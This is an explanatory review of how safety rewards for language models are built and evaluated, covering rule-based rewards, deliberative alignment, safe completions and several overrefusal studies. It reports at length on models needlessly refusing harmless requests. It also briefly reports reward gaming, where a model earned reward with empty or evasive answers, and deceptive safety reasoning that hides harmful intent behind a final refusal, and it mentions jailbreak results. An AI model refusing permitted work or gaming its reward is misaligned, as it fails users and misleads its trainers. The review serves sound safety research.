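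The human evaluation has a different weakness, which is that the evaluators belonged to the team that invented the method and may have recognized the models even though their names were hidden. In the paper's samples, the rule-trained chatbot refuses requests for malicious code and bomb instructions with the same sentence, which begins "My apologies". The chatbot trained on human labels begins both refusals with "Sorry", so an evaluator who had read many such answers could probably have told the two apart.

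Favouritism is unlikely to explain the difference between 41 refusals and 8, because deciding whether an answer is a refusal leaves little room for it. It matters more for the evaluators' other decision, whether each prompt deserved an answer. A stricter group would have counted some of those 41 refusals as correct.

The human evaluation also included no prompts that called for a soft refusal, so the evidence on how the chatbots respond to suicidal users comes from automatic grading and a few samples.

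### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

No independent replication appears to have been published as of December 2026. An exact one is impossible because OpenAI did not release the models, the training code or the human ratings. Mu and colleagues argued that others could still apply the method to any language model. They estimated that one full run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take at most 80 days on a single A100, a common data-centre chip, or five days on 16 of them. Many university groups could afford that. Hiring and training annotators to produce about 23,500 careful ratings would be harder.

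Later researchers have mostly borrowed the idea of a rule-based safety reward without testing it against human labels. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* adapts this kind of reward for a model that looks up safety rules as it works. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to use tools safely, compares its reward with four alternatives, none of which uses human safety ratings: a simpler rule-based reward, a safety classifier, and two methods that train on machine-selected examples.

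The closest recent experiment compares rules with a language model's overall judgement. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B answer narrow questions about prompts and answers, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions. Eight fixed rules turned the model's replies into a verdict on each answer, and the answer with the better verdict counted as the preferred one. The same model also read a plain-language version of the rules and judged the answers directly. The two methods disagreed on 93 of 443 pairs of answers.

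Lyu and Rahmani then trained Gemma-4-12B on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They tested the results on 1,319 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and on 655 toxic prompts:

| Labels | Safe prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Direct verdicts | 45.6% | 84.8% |
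| Rules, prompt read separately for each answer | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| Rules, prompt read once | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The rules cut needless refusals by about five points compared with direct verdicts, with no detectable change in refusals of toxic prompts. But about four of the five points appeared only when the model interpreted each prompt once and used that reading for all the answers. In the earlier version, it reinterpreted the prompt with each answer, so its reading could change. Mu and colleagues' method also interprets each prompt only once, since their automatic labeller gives it a single response type. Part of the benefit of rules may therefore come from reading the request consistently.

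This only modestly supports Mu and colleagues' view that narrow questions work better than one broad judgement. Lyu and Rahmani used one model and a few hundred pairs they had selected with the rule-based method. They detected refusals by matching patterns at the start of each answer, and did not check whether the other answers were safe.

To replicate this work, most outside researchers would have to find or train a helpful-only model like the one Mu and colleagues used for grading. Other models may refuse to grade some prompts. In a separate test, Llama-3.3-70B failed to classify 8 of 22 harmful prompts about self-harm because it replied with a refusal or a message of support.

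## Which training choices make a model refuse more or less?

Making a chatbot more cautious overall reduces unsafe answers but increases needless refusals, while training it to tell safe requests from unsafe ones more accurately can reduce both.

A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose a model can detect only one thing about a prompt, which is whether it contains the word "kill". During reinforcement learning, refusing every prompt with that word earns more reward than answering every one of them if

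$$\frac{N_u}{N_s}\times\frac{p_u}{p_s}\times\frac{a}{b}>1$$

*N_u* and *N_s* are the numbers of unsafe and safe prompts in training, and *p_u* and *p_s* are the shares of each that contain the word. The model loses *a* points of reward by answering an unsafe prompt and *b* points by refusing a safe one.

Suppose the word appears in 10% of unsafe prompts and 2% of safe ones, with equal numbers of each and equal penalties for both kinds of mistake. A prompt containing the word is then five times as likely to be unsafe as safe, so refusing earns more reward on average. If the developer adds safe prompts until they outnumber the unsafe ones six to one, that ratio falls to 0.83 and answering earns more. Penalizing needless refusals six times as heavily has the same effect. Either way, the model answers both the Python programmer and the would-be murderer unless it learns a better cue than the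 word for telling them apart.

### The mix of prompts

Mu and colleagues tested several training choices on medium-sized chatbots, using PPO and their largest grader and reward model. By default, the chatbot saw every safety prompt once, with about as many safe prompts as prompts that called for a hard refusal. Changing that ratio clearly traded off unsafe answers against needless refusals. Showing the chatbot a larger share of the safety prompts generally made it safer, but also slightly more likely to refuse safe requests. Its refusal style improved the most. The paper charts these results without giving exact figures.

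The default training mix had only about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as safe ones, and the chatbot's soft refusals were poor, probably because it had too little training on this type of reply. Raising the number of soft-refusal prompts to about that of the safe prompts improved the style of these refusals without worsening the other safety measures.

Training only on harmful prompts can make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a small reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In early runs, they used only harmful prompts and rewarded harmless answers. When asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, the model could earn the reward by apologizing, replying with nothing or saying that cocktails are sweet. The reward soon stopped rising, the answers became much shorter, and the model began to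 refuse harmless requests too.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that a model can learn to refuse too much when a safety classifier supplies the whole reward. It describes a second reward that also scores helpfulness and discourages refusals. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, still mix in harmless prompts to keep the model from collapsing into refusal.

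### Changing the weights and removing parts

Mu and colleagues also replaced the fitted weights with hand-set ones and removed parts of the method one at a time. The table corrects the appendix's swapped headings, as before. Differences of less than about three points in the first two columns could be due to chance.

| Training run | Unsafe answers | Safe prompts refused | Hard refusals in ideal style |
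|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, fitted weights | 5.5% | 6.3% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set class values | 3.8% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set class values × 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 67.5% |
| No synthetic demonstrations | 4.2% | 11.2% | 61.7% |
| No reward-model score on safety prompts | 5.9% | 8.7% | 74.4% |
| No rules | 10.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

Both hand-set versions gave fewer unsafe answers than the version with fitted weights, but they also refused more safe prompts. Multiplying the class values by ten strengthened both effects, probably because it reduced the influence of the helpful-only reward model, which often favours answering.

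The original values were too small to teach good style. An ideal refusal earned only two-thirds of a point more than one with stylistic flaws, and the reward model's score could easily outweigh that difference.

Fitting the weights may not fully explain the lower rate of needless refusals. The hand-set values covered only the five classes, which don't account for statements of inability in replies to safe requests. The fitted reward had a separate weight for those statements. A fairer test would also set weights for the propositions by hand.

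Later teams that set weights by hand have chosen quite different balances. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that handles images and text and can ask clarifying questions. When safety and overrefusal had about equal weight, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so its developers gave safety a much larger weight.

The points in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* are much closer together, at a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Neither choice was published with a comparison of several ratios, so it is hard to say which is better.

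The run without rules best isolates their effect, because it kept the synthetic demonstrations and safety prompts but used the helpful-only reward model alone. Adding the rules cut unsafe answers from 10.8% to 5.5%. Needless refusals rose from 4.4% to 6.3%, but that increase could be due to chance.

The rules were also essential for refusal style. Without them, reinforcement learning cut the share of ideal refusals from 56.2% after supervised fine-tuning to zero, because the reward model did not reward the style that the chatbot had learned from the demonstrations.

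Removing the demonstrations instead left safety about the same and raised needless refusals from 6.3% to 11.2%. Before reinforcement learning, the demonstrations had the opposite effect. The supervised model trained with them refused 10.0% of safe prompts, compared with 2.7% for the helpful-only model. The demonstrations included ideal answers to safe requests as well as refusals, which may have given reinforcement learning better responses of both kinds to reinforce. A dataset that increases refusals after supervised fine-tuning can reduce them after reinforcement learning, so findings from studies that stop at the supervised stage may not hold for the final model.

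Removing the reward model's score from the safety prompts made little difference. Needless refusals rose by 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. These measures don't capture the quality of answers to safe requests, which was the main reason for keeping the score.

### A better grader

A larger grader reduced needless refusals while safety stayed about constant. The ranking errors, measured before any reinforcement learning, suggest why:

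| Response type | Smallest grader | Small | Medium | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Soft refusal | 23.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Compliance | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

Even the small grader's reward ranked hard refusals well, but on safe prompts it ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in about one in six comparisons. A developer who uses a small grader to save money is therefore likely to get a chatbot that is safe but refuses too much.

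As the grader got larger, the chatbot's refusal style first got worse and then improved. Mu and colleagues thought that small graders mainly encouraged refusing, so the chatbot learned to refuse well. With mid-sized graders it refused less often but in a worse style, and only the largest grader produced good results on both frequency and style.

The medium grader was much worse than the small grader at recognising statements of inability, yet its reward made far fewer ranking errors on safe prompts. The fitting program can probably compensate for a consistently wrong verdict by reversing the sign of its weight, whereas hand-set weights would not correct for such errors.

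More data for fitting the weights probably wouldn't have helped much, since about 300 prompts per category were enough. But a smaller comparison set would also provide fewer demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and Mu and colleagues didn't test how many the chatbot needs.

### Why refusals spread to safe prompts

Three studies from 2026 look in the training data for the causes of overrefusal. All three rely mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only one also tests reinforcement learning.

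Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, analyse how training on a harmful prompt *x* changes the model's behaviour on another prompt *x′*. They look at the first word of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses. For a small training step,

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal}\mid x')\;\propto\;K(x',x),\qquad K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

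Here *z* contains the model's scores for every possible first word, and ∇_θ *z* describes how those scores change with the model's parameters, θ. When *K* is large, the same parameter changes affect both prompts, so training the model to refuse *x* also makes it more likely to refuse *x′*, even if *x′* is harmless.

Lu and colleagues estimated *K*, which measures similarity between prompts, for 25 toxic prompts, 25 safe prompts with alarming words and 25 ordinary prompts. The toxic prompts and the safe ones with alarming words were very similar and stayed so throughout supervised fine-tuning. Refusals therefore kept spreading from one group to the other.

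Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, showed more directly that refusals spread to harmless prompts. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless prompts before training, and all of them after fine-tuning on only the harmful prompts and refusals.

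Giving benign examples 80% of the weight in training reduced the refusal rate on safe prompts to 71.4%. The rate was 45.4% for looser rewrites that dropped several details of the original. The model was more likely to refuse safe prompts that were closer to the harmful training data.

### Safe data that matches the harmful data

If refusals spread through similarity, the most useful safe examples should be those closest to the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues tested this by comparing 248 examples built from their harmless versions with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They ran the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and again with PPO, using a rule-based reward that checks whether an answer is harmful. These are the results for the uncensored Llama 3. The boundary prompts are hard ones from OR-Bench, a machine-written collection of safe requests that models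 tend to refuse:

| Training | Ordinary chat refused | Maths problems refused | Boundary prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Supervised, ordinary data | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Supervised, matched data | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| PPO, ordinary data | 6.7% | 0% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| PPO, matched data | 4.4% | 0% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

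PPO almost eliminated the extra refusals of chat messages and maths problems, whichever safe data it used. It reduced refusals of boundary prompts only when the training data included similar prompts. Matched data therefore also helps in reinforcement learning, although it had a larger drawback there. With PPO, it reduced refusals of boundary prompts by 41 points but tripled the share of harmful prompts that the model answered.

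Looser rewrites of the matched examples made the supervised model more cautious again. With the loosest rewrites, it refused 60.3% of ordinary chat messages, up from 21.1%, and answered 4.2% of harmful prompts, down from 8.0%.

The gain from matching is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the baseline model was unusually poor. It refused 96% of school maths problems after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a different version of Llama 3 on a similar mixture, and it refused 41% of the OR-Bench prompts they used. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". They counted a reply that avoided a harmful request without such a phrase as an answer, so some of the replies that appear to show a loss of safety may be harmless.

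Kim, Tajwar and colleagues used GRPO with a different reward setup, in which harmless prompts had a separate reward for helpful answers. Adding boundary prompts from OR-Bench to the ordinary instructions reduced refusals while maintaining safety. Boundary prompts thus seem to help in reinforcement learning even when the reward already favours good answers to safe requests.

### Separating similar prompts before safety training

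Lu and colleagues tried to remove the similarity between the model's internal representations of safe and toxic prompts by adding a contrastive stage before the usual supervised training. This stage used the 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 toxic prompts. At a middle layer, it pushed the representations of the two groups apart and pulled those within each group together, while the later layers stayed frozen. They then trained the model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals.

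The fairest comparison is with a model that received the same 250 safe prompts as ordinary training examples. XSTest can't serve as a test here because its prompts were in the training data, so the first three columns show results on OR-Bench. The last three show the share of unsafe answers to 938 toxic prompts:

| Model | Refused: plain training | Refused: safe prompts added | Refused: contrastive stage | Unsafe: plain training | Unsafe: safe prompts added | Unsafe: contrastive stage |
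|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 31% | 17% | 28% | 23% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 47% | 29% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 41% | 15% | 7% | 9% | 9% |

The contrastive stage reduced both needless refusals and unsafe responses in the smallest model. In the other two, it greatly reduced needless refusals and left safety within two points of plain training. This is the pattern expected when a model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and few of the other changes come as close to it. However, the contrastive stage had the advantage of using 500 toxic prompts that the other models never saw. It also lowered scores on some knowledge tests.

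Simply adding the 250 XSTest prompts helped only Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Xue and colleagues got a large effect from 248 examples. Their examples came from the harmful prompts the model was learning to refuse, which may matter more than the number of examples. Their baseline was also much worse.

Lu and colleagues did not test the contrastive stage with reinforcement learning. A developer could add it before PPO, but PPO might then change the same layers and undo the separation between the two groups.

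### The wording of the refusal

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) varied the refusals but kept the prompts the same. A typical refusal in a safety dataset begins with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then explains why. Kim and Kim made three versions of 256 refusals, with only the stock sentence, only the explanation, or both, and fine-tuned base models on each version together with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

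Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters refused 51% to 63% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained on both the stock sentence and the explanation, but 25% to 35% when trained on explanations alone. The judge counted evasive or partial answers as refusals, so these rates are higher than a keyword search would give. Dropping the stock sentence had just as clear an effect in much larger models, reducing the rate from 50% to 25% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 58% to 21% for Qwen2.5-72B.

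Explanations still helped when cut to one sentence, so their advantage over stock refusals does not seem to come from length. A more likely reason is that stock refusals always open the same way. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, Llama-3.1-8B refused 56% of the safe prompts, compared with 29% without it. With fifteen differently worded refusal sentences, it refused 45%, which was lower than with a single sentence (61%) but higher than with none. A model can learn to produce a fixed opening whenever a prompt looks alarming, whereas an explanation has to address the request.

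In another experiment, they attached the stock sentence only to training prompts that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of safe questions containing it, down from 88%, while its results for most other words barely changed. The effect for "kill" was only three questions out of 50.

Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer safe prompts when the explanations it was trained on were specific. It refused 20% of them after training on explanations that named the requested act, and 34% after training on explanations that referred only to "this kind of behavior".

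Without the stock sentence, the models were slightly less safe. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6% of one set of harmful prompts instead of 2%, and Mistral-7B answered 6% instead of none. When GPT-5.1 judged the replies, the rates without the sentence were only 2% for Llama and zero for Mistral. Results on four sets of jailbreak prompts were about the same with and without the sentence.

These findings conflict with Mu and colleagues' behaviour policy, under which an ideal hard refusal contains only the stock sentence. But their largest rule-trained chatbot refused almost none of XSTest's safe prompts, so a stock apology doesn't always lead to overrefusal. Kim and Kim's models learned by imitating data that paired alarming requests with refusals. Mu and colleagues' chatbot was also trained on boundary prompts and lost reward whenever it apologised needlessly, which may have broken the link between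 alarming words and the apology.

Kim and Kim did not use reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how much their change would add to such training. A developer who tried the change with rule-based rewards would have to rewrite the rules as well as the demonstrations, because otherwise the reward would train the model to apologize again.

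## How are safety rewards built for models that reason and use tools?

The chatbots that Mu and colleagues trained answered immediately. Leading models now usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Many can also search the web, look up documents or delete files. A developer can teach such a model to consult the safety policy while it reasons, and can reward the steps it takes before answering as well as the answer.

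### Teaching the model the policy

In Mu and colleagues' method, only the grader reads the policy. The chatbot sees a score and has to work out the rules from it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the text of the policy directly, which the company used for o1 and its later reasoning models:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
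2. For each safety prompt, a program puts the relevant part of the policy into the system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation). A reasoning model then writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge model that can read the policy filters out bad examples.
3. The program deletes the policy from the prompt, and OpenAI fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
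4. The same judge, still with access to the policy, supplies a reward for reinforcement learning.

Deleting the policy from the training prompts forces the model to learn it, because the training examples still contain reasoning about the rules, which the model can reproduce only if it remembers them. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the finished model is never trained on the text of the principles. Neither approach needs people to write or label the safety answers.

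In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends o1 an encoded request for a payment method that would hide a pornography site from the police. The model decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids help with breaking the law, identifies the encoding as a trick, and refuses briefly.

OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering XSTest's safe prompts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching the policy, because o1 was also more capable and had time to reason.

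### Unsafe behaviour that survives the training

Other developers have used the same method to pass safety reasoning from one model to another. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this with seven reasoning models as teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The students learned to reason about safety, but they could still behave unsafely in ways that resembled their behavior before this training.

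The researchers sampled eight answers to every harmful prompt from each student model. On many prompts where a student's single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, so the student could produce a safe answer but did not do so reliably.

A student's internal state at the end of an answer was more like that of the model it had started from when the answer was unsafe than when it was safe. Choosing whichever of the eight answers had the least similar state cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three jailbreak benchmarks. After further training with GRPO, this selection method still cut them by 22% to 48%, so reinforcement learning had not removed the old behaviour. The method also lowered scores on maths and general knowledge by 5% to 11%.

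The unsafe answers resemble the original model's, but this similarity doesn't explain why they persisted after training. The student models may have had too little training on some kinds of request. They were small, and the researchers updated only a small set of added parameters. The same guard model also filtered the training data, supplied the GRPO reward and judged the results. OpenAI's models are much larger and could already reason before their safety training, so they may retain less of this unsafe behavior.

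The recipe still reduced the success rate of an attacking model that kept revising its prompts. The rate fell from 68% with ordinary instruction tuning to 18% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 88% to 68% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

Choosing a teacher was difficult because larger models wrote safer answers themselves but did not consistently produce safer students. Weak teachers also lowered students' scores on maths and knowledge tests. Qwen2.5-14B lost about half its score on these tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

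### Answers between compliance and refusal

Deliberative alignment originally taught models to choose between complying and refusing. That choice depends on how the model interprets the user's intentions, and the interpretation can change with the wording. OpenAI gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

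For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the focus of safety training from the user's request to the model's answer. When given the version of a fireworks request that sounded like an exercise, GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier.

The company first had to rewrite its policy on illegal activity. The old policy required the model to refuse anything that too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether an answer would make the harmful act materially easier. The model can give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, for example, but not instructions. If the user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

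During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose one of three response modes:

- **Direct answer.** The request is harmless, so the model answers it fully.
- **Safe completion.** The policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it, so the model gives general guidance without practical detail.
- **Refusal with redirection.** The model can't safely help even in part. It declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

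What counts as a good refusal has changed since Mu and colleagues' work. In one training example, a user asks about paying only for gum and walking out with a pair of earbuds. The example answer declines, mentions the ethical and legal problems, and recommends saving up for the earbuds. Mu and colleagues' rules would probably have penalised this answer for moralising.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

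In the reinforcement-learning stage, OpenAI uses two reward models that read the prompt and the final answer. One gives a safety score, *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Minor and borderline violations fall in between. The other gives a helpfulness score, *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked (direct helpfulness) or by serving the user's wider interests through a well-explained refusal or a useful alternative (indirect helpfulness). The model can therefore earn a good reward even when it has to decline.

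Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry, and the model writes four answers. The scores are invented:

| Answer | *h* | *s* | *h* × *s* | *h* + *s* | 3*h* + *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step method | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| General overview and ways to protect a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Overview with some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

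With equal weights, multiplying and adding rank the four answers in the same order. But if helpfulness counts three times as much in the sum, the borderline answer ranks first, and the criminal method scores almost as high as the safe overview. Tripling *h* in the product would triple every reward and leave the order unchanged. A developer who multiplies therefore doesn't have to balance the two scales as carefully as Mu and colleagues did with their additive reward.

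Adding also rewards the model for making a harmful answer more useful. In the product, once *s* is zero, extra detail earns nothing.

A weakness of the product is that it treats a useless answer much like a dangerous one. If a bare refusal had an *h* of zero, it would earn the same reward as the step-by-step method, and training would not favor the refusal. Indirect helpfulness reduces this problem. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative might have an *h* of 0.5, and would then earn 0.5.

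Multiplication also can't correct a mistake by the safety judge. If the judge gave the step-by-step method an *s* of 0.8, that answer would earn 0.80 and beat all the others.

### Did safe completions work?

OpenAI tested the approach on two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models had a setup like o4-mini's and the same amount of safety training, but one learned to refuse and the other learned safe completion. The production pair was o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

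The automatic evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and had little effect on the safety of answers to other prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. Part of that rise comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1, safety education 2 and a useful alternative at least 3. Replacing flat refusals with explained ones therefore raises the score even if the model doesn't help more people do what they asked. The explanations may well be better for users.

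For the human evaluation, OpenAI used 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Three to five outside reviewers compared each pair of answers without seeing the models' names or the company's policy. They also rated the safety of each answer from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as safe:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Average safety rating | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 2.51 | 30% |
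| Controlled pair, safe completion | 90% | 2.57 | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 2.46 | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 2.59 | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Without the ties, the safe-completion model won about 64% of comparisons in each pair. The safety gains are smaller but statistically significant in OpenAI's tests of the average ratings. The share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair.

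These reviewers preferred the safe-completion models, and their judgement is better evidence than that of Mu and colleagues' in-house evaluators because it didn't depend on the policy that the reward enforced.

The production pair can't isolate the effect of the training method, because GPT-5 also differed from o3 in architecture, training data and general ability, any of which could have made it safer or more helpful. The controlled pair avoids most of these differences, but it tests all the changes in the method together, including the new demonstrations. OpenAI didn't report a run that added *h* and *s* instead of multiplying them, so the experiment supports safe-completion training but doesn't show how much multiplying them contributed.

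OpenAI ran a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of which looked dangerous but were harmless. In the controlled comparison, the model trained with safe completion was about as safe as the other model and scored roughly half a point higher on helpfulness. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on both measures. A judge rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

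Contrary to the other results from the controlled pair, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers than the refusal-trained one to malicious requests for help with illegal acts. OpenAI thought the additional failures were probably minor, because unsafe answers to malicious prompts were generally less severe after the new training. This is plausible, since a model that tries to say something useful to a would-be criminal has more chances to say too much than one that answers with a single sentence. OpenAI also measured severity as a share of all answers, which rules out that the drop in severity came only from extra minor violations diluting the serious ones.

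### When general guidance is still unsafe

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), an outside benchmark, raises doubts about the middle response mode. It contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. It scores answers much as OpenAI's reward does, multiplying helpfulness by a safety score of 0 or 1.

GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of 20 models, at 0.56, and the mean was 0.42. A perfect score isn't realistic, because a safe answer to a malicious request can rarely help much. If bare refusals count as zero, a model that gave one to every malicious prompt and answered the rest perfectly would score 0.67. On ambiguous prompts alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the average model 0.48. The models lost most of those points by giving unsafe answers. When a model stayed safe on both the benign and the ambiguous version of a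 prompt, its helpfulness was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous one.

Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the answers to ambiguous prompts by the kind of help they gave. High-level answers that stayed on the risky topic were often unsafe even without instructions, because explaining how something fails can reveal its weak points. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often. In the car-theft example, advice on protecting a car would be better to train on than a vague account of how thieves defeat the lock.

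Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the answers and GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, so the two highest-ranked models were both used to make the test. The ranking is therefore less reliable than the difference between the kinds of answer.

### Rewards for the reasoning

OpenAI's two scores depend on the final answer, so a model could reason towards a crime and still get the highest scores by refusing at the end. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reward that also scores the reasoning. On harmful prompts, it multiplies a score for the safety of the whole chain of thought by a score for how early the model recognises the risk. A separate part of the reward scores the answer. Harmless prompts get a different reward that discourages refusals, since a model that looked for danger in every request would probably refuse too many.

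### Looking up the rules

A model that has memorised a policy may apply it where it doesn't belong. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* gives the example of a model trained on reasoning about safety rules, which applied its harassment policy to the question "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" and refused to answer. The paper instead proposes Adaptive Safe Context Learning (ASCL), which keeps 107 safety rules in a separate document. The model decides whether to look any of them up, then reasons about whether they apply.

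The reward is a sum inside a product:

$$R=P_h\,P_f\,(R_s+R_c-P_r)$$

*R_s* is the safety score, worth 1.5 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on sensitive ones (the developers' name for boundary prompts). *R_c* adds 1 for answering a sensitive prompt. *P_r* subtracts 0.4 for each faulty lookup, such as one with a missing argument. *P_h* sets the whole reward to zero if the model presents invented rules as ones it looked up. *P_f* penalises a badly formatted response, such as one without a final answer.

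A refusal of a harmful request therefore receives a reward of 1.5 if it has no errors, 1.1 if it includes one faulty lookup, and 0 if it includes an invented rule. For a sensitive prompt, a good answer receives 1.5 and a needless refusal receives 0.5.

The reward for sensitive prompts adds *R_s* and *R_c*, so an unsafe answer can earn twice as much as a needless refusal. The unsafe answer loses the 0.5 for safety but can keep the 1 for compliance, while the refusal earns only the 0.5. Multiplying *R_s* by *R_c* for these prompts would prevent this.

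The developers fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on about 3,500 examples and then used reinforcement learning. The table gives their average share of safe answers on five safety benchmarks and of refusals on five overrefusal benchmarks. The last column leaves out OR-Bench, because the sensitive training prompts came from the same collection:

| Model | Safe answers | Safe prompts refused | Refused, without OR-Bench |
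|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 65.7% | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 16.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 68.9% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.2% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 73.8% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 97.6% | 17.0% | 9.1% |
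| Qwen3-14B, with reinforcement learning | 98.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Across all five benchmarks combined, the finished models were far safer than the originals and refused no more often. Excluding OR-Bench, they refused about 1.5 to 2 times as often as the originals, but the large gain in safety still justifies that increase. The safety figures may be slightly inflated because Qwen3Guard both supplied the reward and judged the tests.

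### Why a tiny penalty stopped the lookups

During reinforcement learning, the models looked up the rules more and more often. To curb this, the developers gave Qwen3-4B a penalty of 0.1 for each lookup on sensitive prompts, but within 50 training steps the model had stopped looking up rules for those prompts altogether.

GRPO probably explains why such a small penalty had such a large effect. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when answers are otherwise equal, a small penalty produces the same training signal as a large one. Suppose a group contains eight equally good answers, and four of them used a lookup. Those four earn 1.4 and the others earn 1.5, so the average is 1.45 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The training signals are then −1 and +1, the same as if the four answers had been harmful and earned nothing.

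The developers instead changed how much each answer counts. They multiply its usual GRPO signal by

$$w_i\;\propto\;\left(\frac{|G|}{N_i}\right)^{\tau}$$

where |*G*| is the size of the group, *N_i* is the number of answers in it that made the same choice about lookups as answer *i*, and τ is 0.5. The weights average 1 before the program clips extreme values. If six of eight answers used a lookup, each of those gets a weight of 0.85, and each of the other two gets 1.46. The rarer choice has more influence, but only the reward determines whether training encourages it.

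By the end of training, the model consulted the rules about 10% less than with plain GRPO. It was no safer and refused slightly more safe prompts (6.0% compared with 4.4%), but its average on general reasoning rose from 76.5% to 79.1%.

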